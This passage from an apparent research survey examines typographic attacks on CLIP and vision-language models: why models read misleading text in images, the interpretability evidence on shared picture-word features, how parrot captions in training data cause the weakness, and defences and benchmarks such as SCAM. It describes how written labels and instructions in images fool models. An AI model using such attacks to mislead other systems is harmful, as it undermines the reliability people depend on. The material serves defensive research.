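- $q$, the photograph with the string pasted on it

Let $L(a,b)$ be CLIP's contrastive loss for matching $a$ with $b$ after multiplying both vectors by $W$. The full objective for the "forget to spell" projection is

$$L_{\text{forget}} = L(p,n) + L(q,n) + L(q,p) - L(w,t) - L(q,w) - L(q,t) + \gamma\,\lVert I - WW^{T}\rVert$$

Minimising the first three terms keeps photographs close to the names of their objects, with or without pasted text. The next three have minus signs, so training makes it harder to match writing with the corresponding string. Reversing the signs of all six produces the opposite projection, "learn to spell". The final versions of both projections omit two of the six terms because results were better without them.

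The last term encourages $W$ to be orthogonal, so that its rows have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. An orthogonal projection can rotate the space and discard some directions, but it cannot stretch or distort what remains. If it removes CLIP's ability to read while preserving object recognition, the two abilities must already have depended largely on different directions. The "forget to spell" projection classified 50.4% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly with the orthogonality term, but only 12.9% without it.

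| Task | Original CLIP | "Forget to spell" | "Learn to spell" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying clean photographs | 56.7% | 50.4% | 0.2% |
| Classifying photographs with pasted text | 33.0% | 40.6% | 0.1% |
| Matching pictures of real words with typed words | 76.3% | 1.4% | 91.9% |
| Matching pictures of nonsense strings with typed strings | 61.9% | 0.1% | 88.2% |

CLIP's ability to read can be clearly separated from its ability to recognise objects. The "forget to spell" projection kept 256 dimensions and lost almost all ability to read, but still recognised most of the objects that CLIP recognised. The "learn to spell" projection did the reverse with only 64 dimensions.

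The first projection helped considerably as a defence. Materzyńska and colleagues made a test set of 180 photographs of typographic attacks, using 20 objects and eight attack words. Other researchers later used this set to test their own defences. The projection raised accuracy on the photographs from 49.4% to 77.2%, although its training included only computer-generated text. But it still misclassified more than a fifth of them, and it lowered accuracy on clean ImageNet images by 6.3 percentage points, well above the one-point loss that Hufe and colleagues later set as a limit. It is also unsuitable for anyone who needs the model to read signs.

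### Linked but separable

The two studies' results can both be true. Materzyńska and colleagues themselves described the findings of Lemesle and colleagues as consistent with their own. A simplified example puts numbers on the earlier idea that CLIP could represent iPods and the word "iPod" separately and still match both to the same label. Let $o$ be the direction that stands for what an iPod looks like and $w$ the direction for the written word "iPod", with the two at right angles. Training might give the typed label a vector halfway between them:

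$$t = \frac{o + w}{\sqrt{2}}$$

A photograph of an iPod and a picture of the word "iPod" then each have a cosine similarity of about 0.71 to the label, but a similarity of 0 to each other. In this example, removing the direction $w$ stops the attack. In the real model, the two directions probably overlap a little, which would explain why the image encoder could sometimes match photographs directly with pictures of words.

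Multimodal neurons are compatible with this account too. If one neuron responds to both iPods and the word "iPod", and another responds only to the word, the two together still distinguish the object from its name. Arias and colleagues found both kinds of neuron for colours in CLIP. Some respond to a particular colour word in any ink, while others respond to both a colour and its name.

Researchers can also separate words from objects without training a projection. In *CLIP in Mirror*, Wang, Yang and colleagues used the fact that a dog still looks like a dog in a mirror, while most words become unreadable. Flipping a clean image barely changed CLIP's vector, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98. When the image had text added, the similarity fell to 0.82. They used the differences to estimate which parts of the vector came from writing, and found that many dimensions carried some information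 about both writing and objects. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) similarly attributes the vulnerability to "localized entanglement" that researchers can undo.

Teker and colleagues found one possible reason why CLIP so often favours the written word. In the Stroop images, the directions for written words were on average about twice as long as those for ink colours. Shifting an image's vector from one written word to another always changed which label CLIP preferred, but shifting it from one ink colour to another did so in only 36.7% of cases. The researchers caution that their method may underestimate the influence of colour, and they did not test words against objects.

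### Which components rely on writing in ordinary photographs

In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) looked for cases in which CLIP relied on writing already in ImageNet photographs, whereas the studies above added text to images or used images of text alone. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each of CLIP's image vectors as a combination of a few features from a large set. The autoencoder had 30,000 features, which they call components, and used at most 64 for any image. The components included ones for image captions, watermarks, and the letter "O" or the digit zero.

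A component may be active without affecting the answer, so the researchers estimated how much each one contributed:

$$R_j = a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

Here $a_j$ is the activation of component *j*, and $y$ is the image's similarity to a candidate label. The product approximates how much the similarity would fall if the component were switched off. For each label, the researchers recorded every component's usual contribution on correct images. Then, in images of other things that scored highly for that label, they flagged components whose contribution was more than three standard deviations above normal.

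Dreyer and colleagues inspected the flagged components and identified 232 ways in which CLIP could go wrong. Of these, 21 involved writing in the image. Far more came from ambiguous labels, including 76 from words with several meanings, such as "crane", and 78 from compound nouns. These are counts of distinct problems, not misclassified images, so they do not measure how often writing causes an error. Dreyer and colleagues examined only the final layer, so their results cannot show where in the network words and objects first become linked.

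Fuller labels and phrases such as "an image of a" helped CLIP distinguish real examples from images with misleading text. Linear classifiers trained on the same image vectors classified these images better than matching the vectors to typed labels did. The vectors therefore still contained useful information about the objects, and some of the errors came from comparing the vectors with the labels.

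## Features shared by images and text inside language models

OpenAI trained CLIP to match pictures with captions, so it is not very surprising that some of its neurons respond both to a thing and to its written name. A generative vision-language model, by contrast, usually starts with a language model trained only on text, which then learns to write about images. Researchers have found neurons and features inside these language models that link pictures with words, even when the image encoder had never learned from captions.

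These studies involve three inputs that are easy to confuse: a picture of an apple, the word "apple" typed in the prompt, and the word "apple" written inside a picture. Most of the studies compare only the first two. Typographic attacks use the third, so most of the evidence applies to them only indirectly.

### Neurons that turn pictures into caption words

In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) studied a model that combined BEIT, an image encoder trained on images without captions, with GPT-J, a language model trained only on text. A single linear layer connected them by converting each of BEIT's 196 patch vectors to the length of GPT-J's word vectors. Only this layer was trained on pairs of images and captions, while both networks stayed frozen.

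Most of the translation from images to words probably happens inside GPT-J rather than in the linear layer that converts image patches into its input. To test the layer, the researchers looked up the words whose GPT-J vectors were closest to each converted patch. For one patch of a snowboarder photograph, these included "heels", "merits" and "flames". On CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to rate how well a text fits an image, the words found this way averaged 19.17, no better than the 19.22 for random vectors. GPT-J's captions scored 23.62.

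To find the neurons responsible, the researchers gave each one a score for its contribution to the first noun in the caption:

$$g_{k,c} = Z_k\,\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial Z_k}$$

Here $Z_k$ is the value of neuron *k* after the model has processed the image, and $y_c$ is the model's score for the caption word *c*. Like the score Dreyer and colleagues used for CLIP's components, the product roughly estimates the effect of switching the neuron off.

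When a neuron is active, it adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, which makes some words more likely to come next. The researchers identified these words for the 100 highest-scoring neurons for each image. For example, one neuron in layer 14 responds to the parts of an image that show a horse and promotes "horses", "racing" and "ponies". About half of the neurons promoted mostly recognisable English words, and these words fitted the images almost as well as GPT-J's captions did. Most of the top neurons were in layers 5 to 10 of 28.

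The researchers then switched off the top-scoring neurons for each image. Switching off 6,400 of them, about 1.4% of GPT-J's total, lowered the probability of the original caption word by 80% on average. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons in the same layers had little effect. The table shows how four captions changed.

| Original caption | 100 top neurons off | 800 off | 6,400 off |
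|---|---|---|---|
| a dog with a cat | a lion and a zebra | a tiger and a tiger | a tiger |
| a man surfing on a wave | a man in a kayak on a lake | a man in a kayak | a girl in the water |
| a man and his horse | the soldiers on the road | the soldiers | the soldiers |
| a cake with a message written on it | (unchanged) | a cake | the day |

All four captions stayed the same when the researchers removed 6,400 random neurons. Captions generated without the top neurons are still fluent, and many mention something related, so other neurons probably still carry general information such as "animal" or "water".

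The experiment shows that links between pictures and words can arise without CLIP's matching objective. But the researchers chose the neurons for their influence on the caption word, so removing them was likely to make that word less probable. The neurons are also "multimodal" in a different sense from CLIP's, because they respond to a picture and promote a word in the output. The researchers did not test whether the neurons also respond when a user types "horse", and they did not test words written in pictures. The caption for the cake mentions a message but omits its wording.

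A single linear layer may be enough to join the two networks because they already organise concepts in similar ways. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) compared separately trained vision and language models and found that their representations converge toward a shared semantic space in deeper layers.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

A language model may represent a concept with a combination of neurons, which is why many researchers look for features instead. They often use a sparse autoencoder, the method that Dreyer and colleagues applied to CLIP's image vectors. Given an activation vector $x$ from inside the model, the autoencoder computes

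$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

The list $f$ has many more entries than $x$, and ReLU sets negative entries to zero. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ as close as possible to $x$ while penalising large entries in $f$, so only a few entries are nonzero at once. Each entry is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of $W_d$ is that feature's direction. Researchers name the feature after the inputs that activate it.

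In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models. They used only text for this training, but the resulting features also responded to images. Claude could already process images, and this result means that it used some of the same directions for pictures as for typed words.

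Anthropic reports that one feature in Claude responds to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and to discussions of it in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek. When Anthropic amplified this feature, Claude's answers began to focus on the bridge. This test shows that the feature can influence what Claude writes, but it does not measure how much Claude relies on the feature to recognise the bridge in a photograph.

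The name may also be misleading. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, points out that the text has nothing to do with the bridge most of the time the feature is active, so the name describes only the strongest responses. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. Convincing example images are therefore weak evidence unless changing the feature also changes the model's behaviour.

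### Where pictures and typed words meet

Researchers disagree about how early a language model begins to represent a picture and a typed word in similar ways. In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) used a linear layer to connect a frozen CLIP encoder to a frozen Gemma 2 language model. Because the language model was unchanged, they could use sparse autoencoders that others had trained on its text activations. At each layer, they checked how well text features could reconstruct the image vectors, and whether the descriptions of the three most active features matched anything in the image.

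In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the image and text activations of LLaVA-NeXT, a successor to LLaVA. Human raters described what activated each feature in images and in text, without assuming the two would match. They counted a feature as multimodal if the two descriptions agreed.

In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) took Gemma 3's internal vector for a typed word, such as "Jupiter", and had a program adjust a grey image until the image's vector at the same layer pointed in a similar direction. They then asked GPT-5 what the image showed. If GPT-5 identified Jupiter, the vector for the typed word must have contained information about what the planet looks like.

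| Language model | Evidence of a match between pictures and words | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Neurons respond to an object and promote its name | Mostly layers 5 to 10 of 28 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Text features describe what the image shows | Around layer 18 of 26 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | Raters judge features to be multimodal | Increasingly from layer 8 to layer 24 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Images made to match a typed word are recognisable | From layer 1 of 34 for some concepts |

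When told the category, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the images for animals and activities, and more than 70% of those for seasons, at layer 1 of Gemma 3. Without the category, it reliably recognised only animals. The method failed almost completely for famous people and nationalities, but this may be because such images are hard to make, so Wybitul and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound.

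In another test, the typed word "apple" was more similar to ordinary photographs of apples than to those of oranges in Gemma 3's early and late layers, and the reverse held for "orange". The match disappeared in Gemma 3's middle layers but persisted in the middle layers of a second model, InternVL 3, so the gap may be specific to Gemma 3.

The results for the two Gemma models are compatible because Venhoff and colleagues used a stricter test. They required text features to account for the image vectors as they were, while Wybitul and colleagues subtracted a baseline for images and another for text, which removes much of the general difference between them. The vectors for a picture of an apple might lean toward "apple" from the first layer, but the language model's usual features might only be able to describe them in later layers. The training also differed, since Google trained Gemma 3's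 language model on images, while Venhoff and colleagues left theirs frozen.

Some of the early match in Gemma 3 could also come from its SigLIP encoder, which had already learned to match images with text. The same applies to the CLIP encoders that the other two teams used. The BEIT experiment is the clearest evidence that a matching objective is unnecessary.

How close image vectors get to text vectors also depends on how the model receives images. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) found that image vectors gradually move toward the region occupied by text when they enter the language model as ordinary tokens, but stay apart from it throughout when the model adds image information separately at each layer. This result comes from projecting the vectors into three dimensions, so it gives only a rough picture.

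### How many features are shared

No reliable figure exists for how many features images and text share. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) compared the 1% of features in LLaVA 1.5 that were most active for an object's picture with the 1% most active for its name, and found some overlap for most of the objects examined. The researchers describe this part of their work as preliminary.

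Other features respond only to images or only to text. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained an autoencoder with separate sets of features for images and text. The image-only features mostly responded to backgrounds and spatial layout, and the text-only features mostly responded to expressions of uncertainty or inference, such as "implies". This separation makes sense because captions rarely describe the whole background, and photographs have no equivalent of wording that expresses uncertainty.

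A sparse autoencoder may learn separate image and text features for the same object. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, separately identified the image and caption directions for 65 kinds of object in image-text encoders. The average cosine distance between an object's two directions was 0.511 (a cosine similarity of about 0.49), so they were related but far from identical. An autoencoder with enough capacity can reconstruct the vectors more accurately by giving each direction its own feature than by using one feature for both. The number of shared features therefore depends partly on how researchers train the autoencoder.

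### Steering answers about a picture

Rajaram and colleagues tested whether shifting LLaVA-NeXT's image activations along a concept's direction changes what the model says about an image. They averaged the activations for one class of object, subtracted the average for another class, and added the difference to every image token of a new picture. This changed the answers in predictable ways. When they shifted the activations for a picture of hay bales on a farm toward "pizza", the model described a picnic, keeping the outdoor setting but changing what was in it.

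Vectors of the same kind built from the objects' typed names worked no better than random ones. If LLaVA-NeXT used a single interchangeable representation for a pictured pizza and the typed word "pizza", the vector built from the typed word should have worked too.

The likely reason is that features that respond to both images and text are more common in later layers, where the model no longer uses the image tokens much. Blanking out all the image tokens in an early layer ruined the model's descriptions, but doing so after layer 12 had almost no effect on their coherence. By then, the model had apparently moved the information it needed into the text tokens. A feature can therefore respond to both a picture and a word without contributing to the answer about the picture. The blanking test is imperfect because a coherent description can still be wrong.

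Despite this result, a paper label could still fool LLaVA-NeXT. The label reaches the model as part of the image, through the CLIP encoder, and may affect the image tokens in the same way that a picture does. *SAVERA* (2026) cites earlier work in which changing sparse features in an image encoder altered the language model's output.

### Are neurons the right unit?

Sparse autoencoders became popular partly because individual neurons seemed to mix unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) argues that researchers misread such examples and that most neurons are understandable. Cammarata, who also worked on the 2021 study of CLIP's neurons, estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the language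 model Qwen3-32B have one main function. About 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one function.

On this account, a neuron's apparently unrelated responses often develop from one another. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A multimodal neuron could develop similarly, responding to one form of a concept at first and gradually to others.

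*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, reports that removing the weakest 92.2% of the activations of one large class of neurons in a newer Qwen model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single dominant role, though some did have several. But understanding each neuron would not necessarily make the whole model easy to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applies the same limit on error to 23 models and finds that larger models need more neurons but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number needed for each token rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest.

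*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, examines both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the name "John" in response to both prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and unrelated prompts about the writer of the fourth Gospel.

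As that example suggests, a neuron that promotes the word "iPod" might fire because the model has recognised an iPod or because it has read the word on a label. The model could represent the object and the label separately until it selects an output word. Schwettmann and colleagues identified multimodal neurons by the words the neurons promote, so this explanation could apply to some of them.

The three neuron studies from 2026 concern text. Rajaram and colleagues studied images, comparing neurons with autoencoder features in LLaVA-NeXT. Raters judged a larger share of both to be multimodal in deeper layers, and they found features only slightly easier to interpret than neurons. But features were better at reproducing the vectors that changed the model's answers, and as few as 20 features worked about as well as a full vector. Neurons and features are both useful, but a concept such as "pizza"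 is easier to describe with a few features than with single neurons.

### Words written inside the picture

Wybitul and colleagues incidentally found evidence about words written in images. Their program could produce any image whose vector matched the typed word's, and for many concepts it produced an image containing text that described the concept rather than a picture of the thing itself. This happened from layer 1 onward. The researchers did not count these images, but the images suggest that Gemma 3 aligns pictures, typed words and words written in images for some concepts, much as CLIP's multimodal neurons respond to several forms of one concept.

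Any model that can read can be expected to link a word written in an image with the same word typed as text. It is harder to tell whether the model also links the written word with the object's appearance. A picture of an object and a picture of its name could each resemble the typed word without resembling each other, as in the earlier example of the iPod and its written name. Wybitul and colleagues compared images with typed words, but did not compare pictures of objects with pictures of their names.

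*Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) looked for features that activate when a user asks a question such as "What does the sign say?" It found some that reliably respond to text in images, along with attention heads that focus on letter shapes. These features show that the language model processes written words, but a feature for reading signs does not necessarily respond to the objects the signs name.

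The clearest example of one feature responding to all three inputs comes from an image-text encoder. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) trained a version of CLIP to use sparse features from the start, and named each feature after the typed words that activated it most. The images that most strongly activated its "dog" and "cat" features included photographs, abstract logos and written text. A generative model built on such an encoder could get the link between the written word and the animal from the encoder, before its language model processes either.

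## Training captions that repeat the words in the picture

Parrot captions are a likely reason CLIP learned to read, even though its developers never gave it a separate reading task. These web captions repeat words visible in the image, so training on them rewards a model for reading those words. Multimodal neurons may help explain how a written word changes CLIP's answer, but they don't explain why CLIP learned to read.

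In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues tested this explanation by counting such captions and training new models with and without them. They found good evidence that the captions teach CLIP to read, but they did not test their models against typographic attacks. Researchers at Apple ran that test in *Less is More* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). A CLIP model trained only on images without text lost just two percentage points of accuracy under attack.

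### How often captions repeat visible words

OpenAI has not published CLIP's training data, so Lin and colleagues examined LAION-2B, a public collection of nearly two billion image-caption pairs from the web. Other developers had used it to train OpenCLIP, an open counterpart to OpenAI's model. The researchers ran a text-recognition program on every image and calculated what share of the caption's words it had found there:

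$$r = \frac{|C \cap T|}{|C|}$$

Here $C$ is the set of words in the caption and $T$ is the set of words in the image. One caption in the collection is "Be Mine Wall Clock", and the clock in the picture has "Be Mine" written on it, so $r$ is 2/4, or 0.5. The researchers counted any caption with $r$ above zero as a parrot caption.

The program found text in 54.6% of the images. About 61% of those images, or a third of the collection, had a caption that shared at least one word with the text in the image. An early version of the study gave the 61% figure as over 90%, which contradicted its own table. The version published in 2024 gives it as over 60%.

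Across the collection, 15.4% of caption words also appeared in the image. The share rose to 30.5% when the researchers allowed for small differences in spelling, to catch words that the program had misread. Both figures are rough, because the program struggled with images containing more than 100 words and a common word such as "the" can appear in both places by chance.

### How much CLIP's scores depend on the text

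Lin and colleagues next measured how much the visible words contribute to the CLIP score, the cosine similarity CLIP computes between an image and its caption. They erased the text from each image and filled the gap using the surrounding pixels. Since any erasure might lower the score, they also made control images by erasing an area using the shape of text from a different image.

| Image | Mean CLIP score |
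|---|---|
| No text in the original | 0.322 |
| Text left in place | 0.336 |
| All text erased | 0.297 |
| Random areas of similar shape erased | 0.326 |
| Only the words repeated in the caption erased | 0.299 |
| Random areas shaped like those words erased | 0.334 |

Erasing all the text lowered the mean score by 0.038, while erasing random areas lowered it by 0.010, so roughly 0.03 came from the text itself. Erasing only the words that the caption repeated had almost the same effect as erasing all the text, even though it removed less of the picture. In the invented example of the labelled apple, a difference of 0.03 was enough to give "iPod" a probability of 95%.

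Removing the text raised the scores of some images, probably because the text had nothing to do with the caption, as with a watermark or the name "EMILY" on a bag.

### Choosing data by CLIP score

The LAION team used OpenAI's CLIP to filter LAION-2B, discarding every pair with a CLIP score below 0.28 to remove captions that did not fit their images. This filter favours parrot captions. Suppose two pairs would each score 0.26 on what the pictures show. If one caption also repeats words visible in its image, the extra 0.03 lifts that pair over the threshold, and the filter discards only the other. The filtered data therefore contains a higher share of parrot captions than a random sample of the web, so training on it rewards a new model more for learning to read text in images.

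Lin and colleagues found that image-caption pairs with very high CLIP scores can be poor training data for recognizing objects. They selected sets of three million pairs according to how much erasing the text from the images changed the score, and trained a ResNet on each set. The pairs whose score rose when the text was erased had a mean CLIP score of 0.319, and the model trained on them classified 18.1% of ImageNet images correctly. The pairs whose score fell by at least 0.3 had a higher mean, 0.376, but the model trained on them classified only 0.9% correctly.

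The researchers compared how strongly trained models respond to writing by making pictures of single words on plain backgrounds and measuring their similarity to the same words entered as text. The average similarity was 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP and 0.368 for OpenCLIP, as one would expect if filtering had strengthened the tendency. But OpenCLIP was also trained on five times as much data, and similarity values from different models are not strictly comparable.

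Better evidence comes from CC12M, whose captions were selected by rules instead of CLIP scores. Only 6.2% of its caption words appeared in the images, less than half the share in LAION-2B. Text in the images also did less harm to training. With three million pairs from CC12M, a ResNet reached 20.5% on ImageNet when trained on a random sample and 16.1% when trained only on images with text. For LAION-2B, the figures were 20.4% and 7.1%. When Westerhoff and colleagues tested attacks directly, a model trained on an unfiltered web collection had an accuracy of 88.7%, and one trained on a subset chosen by CLIP score had an accuracy of 71.2%.

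Filtering cannot be the whole explanation, though. Lin and colleagues also tested a model trained on 1.28 billion unfiltered pairs from DataComp, a benchmark for comparing ways of selecting training data. Its similarity for pictures of words was 0.338, higher than for OpenAI's CLIP. A model can apparently learn to read from ordinary web captions, and filtering by CLIP score makes the effect stronger.

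### Training with and without text in the images

Lin and colleagues tested the effect of the data directly by changing it while keeping the models the same. They drew three sets of 12 million image-text pairs from LAION-2B and trained a ResNet and a vision transformer on each. The table shows the models' accuracy on ImageNet.

| Training images | ResNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 36.0% | 31.4% |
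| Only images without text | 40.9% | 37.0% |
| Only images with text | 12.9% | 12.9% |

Models trained only on images with text responded most strongly to pictures of words but were poor at recognising objects. This may be partly because book covers and posters show fewer everyday objects than photographs do. However, another experiment suggests that the captions matter more than the presence of text in the images. The researchers selected three million images that contained text but whose captions repeated none of it. A ResNet trained on these pairs reached 19.3% accuracy, close to the 20.4% for a random sample of the same size. When at least 30% of the words in each caption also appeared in the image, accuracy fell to 3.1%.

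A higher share of repeated words in the captions did not keep improving the models' reading. Lin and colleagues suggest this is because captions made up almost entirely of words visible in the picture tend to be short, which leaves fewer words to learn from.

The researchers also tried a larger cleaned dataset. They removed every LAION-2B image in which their program had detected text, kept pairs with high scores for caption match and visual appeal, and deleted near-duplicates, which left 107 million pairs. A CLIP model trained on these pairs had an average similarity of 0.163 for pictures of words, about half that of OpenAI's CLIP. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 52.6%, compared with 63.3% for OpenAI's model.

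OpenAI trained its model on about four times as many pairs, so that loss of accuracy shouldn't be attributed to the missing text. The model trained on 1.28 billion unfiltered DataComp pairs reached only 45.9% accuracy, despite having 12 times as much data as the model trained on cleaned data. The smaller experiments, which held the number of pairs constant, suggest that removing text improves object recognition.

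### The cost for tasks that require reading

Lin and colleagues measured how much performance a model loses when it doesn't learn to read text in images. They used BLIP, an image-text model that can also answer questions and write captions. They trained it on three million pairs of each kind, then trained it further for each task. VQAv2 contains general questions about photographs, while TextVQA contains questions that require reading. In the retrieval tasks, the model must find the image that matches a caption. TextCaps captions refer to text in the image, while COCO captions mostly do not.

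| Task | Random sample | Only images without text | Only images with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 questions | 71.1% | 71.2% | 68.9% |
| TextVQA questions | 15.4% | 13.7% | 19.1% |
| COCO retrieval | 48.9% | 50.0% | 42.9% |
| TextCaps retrieval | 56.3% | 31.8% | 70.1% |

Training without images that contain text barely affected performance on tasks that don't require reading. It slightly lowered accuracy on TextVQA and cut accuracy on TextCaps retrieval by almost half. Training only on images with text improved reading but worsened performance on the other tasks.

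Parrot captions improve reading only up to a point. In the sets where the CLIP score depended most on the text, TextVQA accuracy peaked at 21.1% and then fell to 18.4% in the most extreme set, while VQAv2 accuracy dropped to 64.2%. A model that has to both read text in images and answer general questions about them needs a mixture of parrot captions and other captions.

### Whether removing text stops the attack

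None of these experiments shows how often a paper label would fool the models. Lin and colleagues tested reading with words on plain backgrounds, with no object beside the text. A model could read such words well and still give more weight to an apple than to the label on it.

Cao and colleagues tested this competition. They started with 1.1 billion image-caption pairs, about 40% of which had text in the image, and made three other training sets. The first contained only the 0.7 billion pairs whose images had no text. The second was a random sample of 0.7 billion pairs, to check whether the size of the dataset mattered. The third kept all 1.1 billion pairs but blurred the text in the images until people could not read it. They trained the same kind of vision transformer on each set for the same number of steps.

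For the attack, they added the name of a wrong category to each of the 50,000 ImageNet test images. They chose the category that OpenAI's CLIP was most likely to confuse with the right one, such as "goose" for a duck, which makes the test hard.

| Training data | Clean images | Images with a wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| All 1.1 billion pairs | 68.7% | 35.7% |
| Random 0.7 billion | 68.2% | 35.7% |
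| All pairs, text blurred | 68.3% | 45.8% |
| 0.7 billion without text | 70.8% | 68.8% |

The attack lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points for the ordinary model and by only two for the model trained without text. Results were similar for a larger vision transformer, where training without text raised accuracy under attack from 41.5% to 74.6%, although the gain on clean images was smaller, at 0.3 points.

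Blurring was much less effective than removal. One possible reason is that text detectors miss some words. If a detector finds one word on a poster and misses another, removal discards the whole poster, but blurring leaves the second word readable. The captions also still contain the blurred words, so any text that remains readable helps match images to captions.

This experiment is strong evidence that training data is a major cause of the vulnerability. All four models had the same architecture and training loss, and each had a joint embedding space, yet one was nearly immune to the attack. A joint embedding space alone therefore does not make a model vulnerable.

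The result does not rule out a role for shared concepts. A model trained on data without text would not learn to read, so it would develop neither an "iPod" neuron that responds to both the object and the written word nor a separate neuron for the word. Cao and colleagues did not examine their models' neurons, so their experiment cannot distinguish between shared and separate representations.

They accept that their model may be unable to read, and recommend a separate text-recognition system for applications that need to read text. That would work for many uses of CLIP, but the application would need its own way to decide when the text should affect the answer.

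### Keeping images that show both the word and the thing

Removing every image with text also discards useful pictures. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023) checked 500 LAION pairs by hand for *T-MARS*. Text was the only link between image and caption in 20.7% of them. In another 19.1%, both the text and the rest of the picture matched the caption, as when a photograph of a wine bottle labelled "vintage" has the caption "vintage wine".

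Their method is meant to remove pairs in which only the text in the image matches the caption, and keep those in which the visual content matches too. A program detects the text in each image and covers it with the average colour of the surrounding pixels. CLIP then scores how well the covered image matches the caption, and the researchers discard the pairs with low scores. They train on the remaining pairs, using the original images. In the sample of 500, the method removed 95 of the 103 pairs linked only by text but kept just 46 of the 96 in which both text and visual content matched.

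On a DataComp collection of 128 million image-caption pairs, a model trained without filtering reached 17.6% accuracy on ImageNet. Filtering by CLIP score raised this to 27.3%, which helps explain why developers use it even though it favours parrot captions. Covering the text in the images before scoring them raised accuracy to 33.0%. In a smaller experiment, Maini and colleagues found that adding pairs whose captions matched only the text in the image harmed accuracy about as much as adding mislabelled images. Pairs whose captions matched both the text and the rest of the picture were about as useful as photographs without text.

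Maini and colleagues did not test typographic attacks either. Their method might protect a model less than removing all text would, because training on a caption such as "vintage wine" still rewards the model for reading the label as well as for recognising the bottle.

Other kinds of filtering offer little protection. In *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on DataComp's curated data were only slightly more robust than models trained on LAION. They note that DataComp favours images similar to those in standard benchmarks and does not specifically remove text or logos. Their attacks also used strings other than correct class names, such as "J^P^N", which could push a model toward "Japan", and logos without any text. The success of these attacks suggests that models learn misleading associations from web data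 in ways other than matching captions to the same words in the image.

Retraining on cleaner data is also expensive, and it doesn't protect models already in use. More recent defences, including those by Liu, Ye and colleagues and in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, instead change how an already trained CLIP model behaves.

Developers of generative models often want them to rely more on text in images. *SimpleOCR* (2026) found that such models did up to 12.7% worse when a question appeared only as writing inside the image than when a user typed it. To fix this, it proposes adding text to the training data rather than removing it, by writing the questions into the images so that the models cannot answer without reading them.

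## Handwritten notes tested on 111 models

Some generative models now almost always ignore a wrong word on a sticky note. In 2026, Lu and colleagues tested four of them on SCAM, a benchmark of photographed label attacks, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini chose the right object for 99.1% of the images. The three smaller open models scored lower, with LLaVA-OneVision-8B at 92.9%, Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 89.7% and InternVL3.5-8B at 78.7%.

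These scores make the models look safer than they are, because an unrelated word on a sticky note is a fairly crude attack. On SELF, a benchmark in which a generative model wrote misleading text to suit each image, GPT-4.1-mini scored only 54.8% and LLaVA-OneVision 11.3%. Newer models are also vulnerable on other tasks. *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection* (2026) found that added text made several model families, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Sonnet 5, substantially worse at telling AI-generated images from real ones. Instructions worked better than random text of the same length and appearance, so the text did more than cover part of the picture.

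SCAM is most useful for comparing models. Westerhoff and colleagues gave the same test to 99 image-text encoders and 12 generative models. All 99 encoders have a joint embedding space, but their accuracy under attack ranged from 32% to 92%, so differences in training and architecture must account for the range.

### The photographs

Nine people took SCAM's 1,162 photographs with different smartphones, in places such as homes, shops and streets. Each photograph shows an object beside a sticky note with an unrelated English word or short phrase handwritten on it. The collection has 660 object labels, 437 of which appear only once, and 206 attack words. Some are everyday words such as "knife", while others, such as "pedestrian" and "no left turn", could matter for self-driving cars.

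Earlier collections of photographed attacks were less varied. RTA-100 has almost as many images, but only 100 objects and 100 attack words, and the set by Materzyńska and colleagues is much smaller. With so few words, a single unusually effective one can distort the average.

Every photograph also has a clean version, with a blank note, and a synthetic version, in which the researchers digitally added the word to the blank note in a standard font and the original ink colour. The synthetic version shows whether digitally added text, which most earlier studies used because it is easy to produce, is a fair substitute for handwriting.

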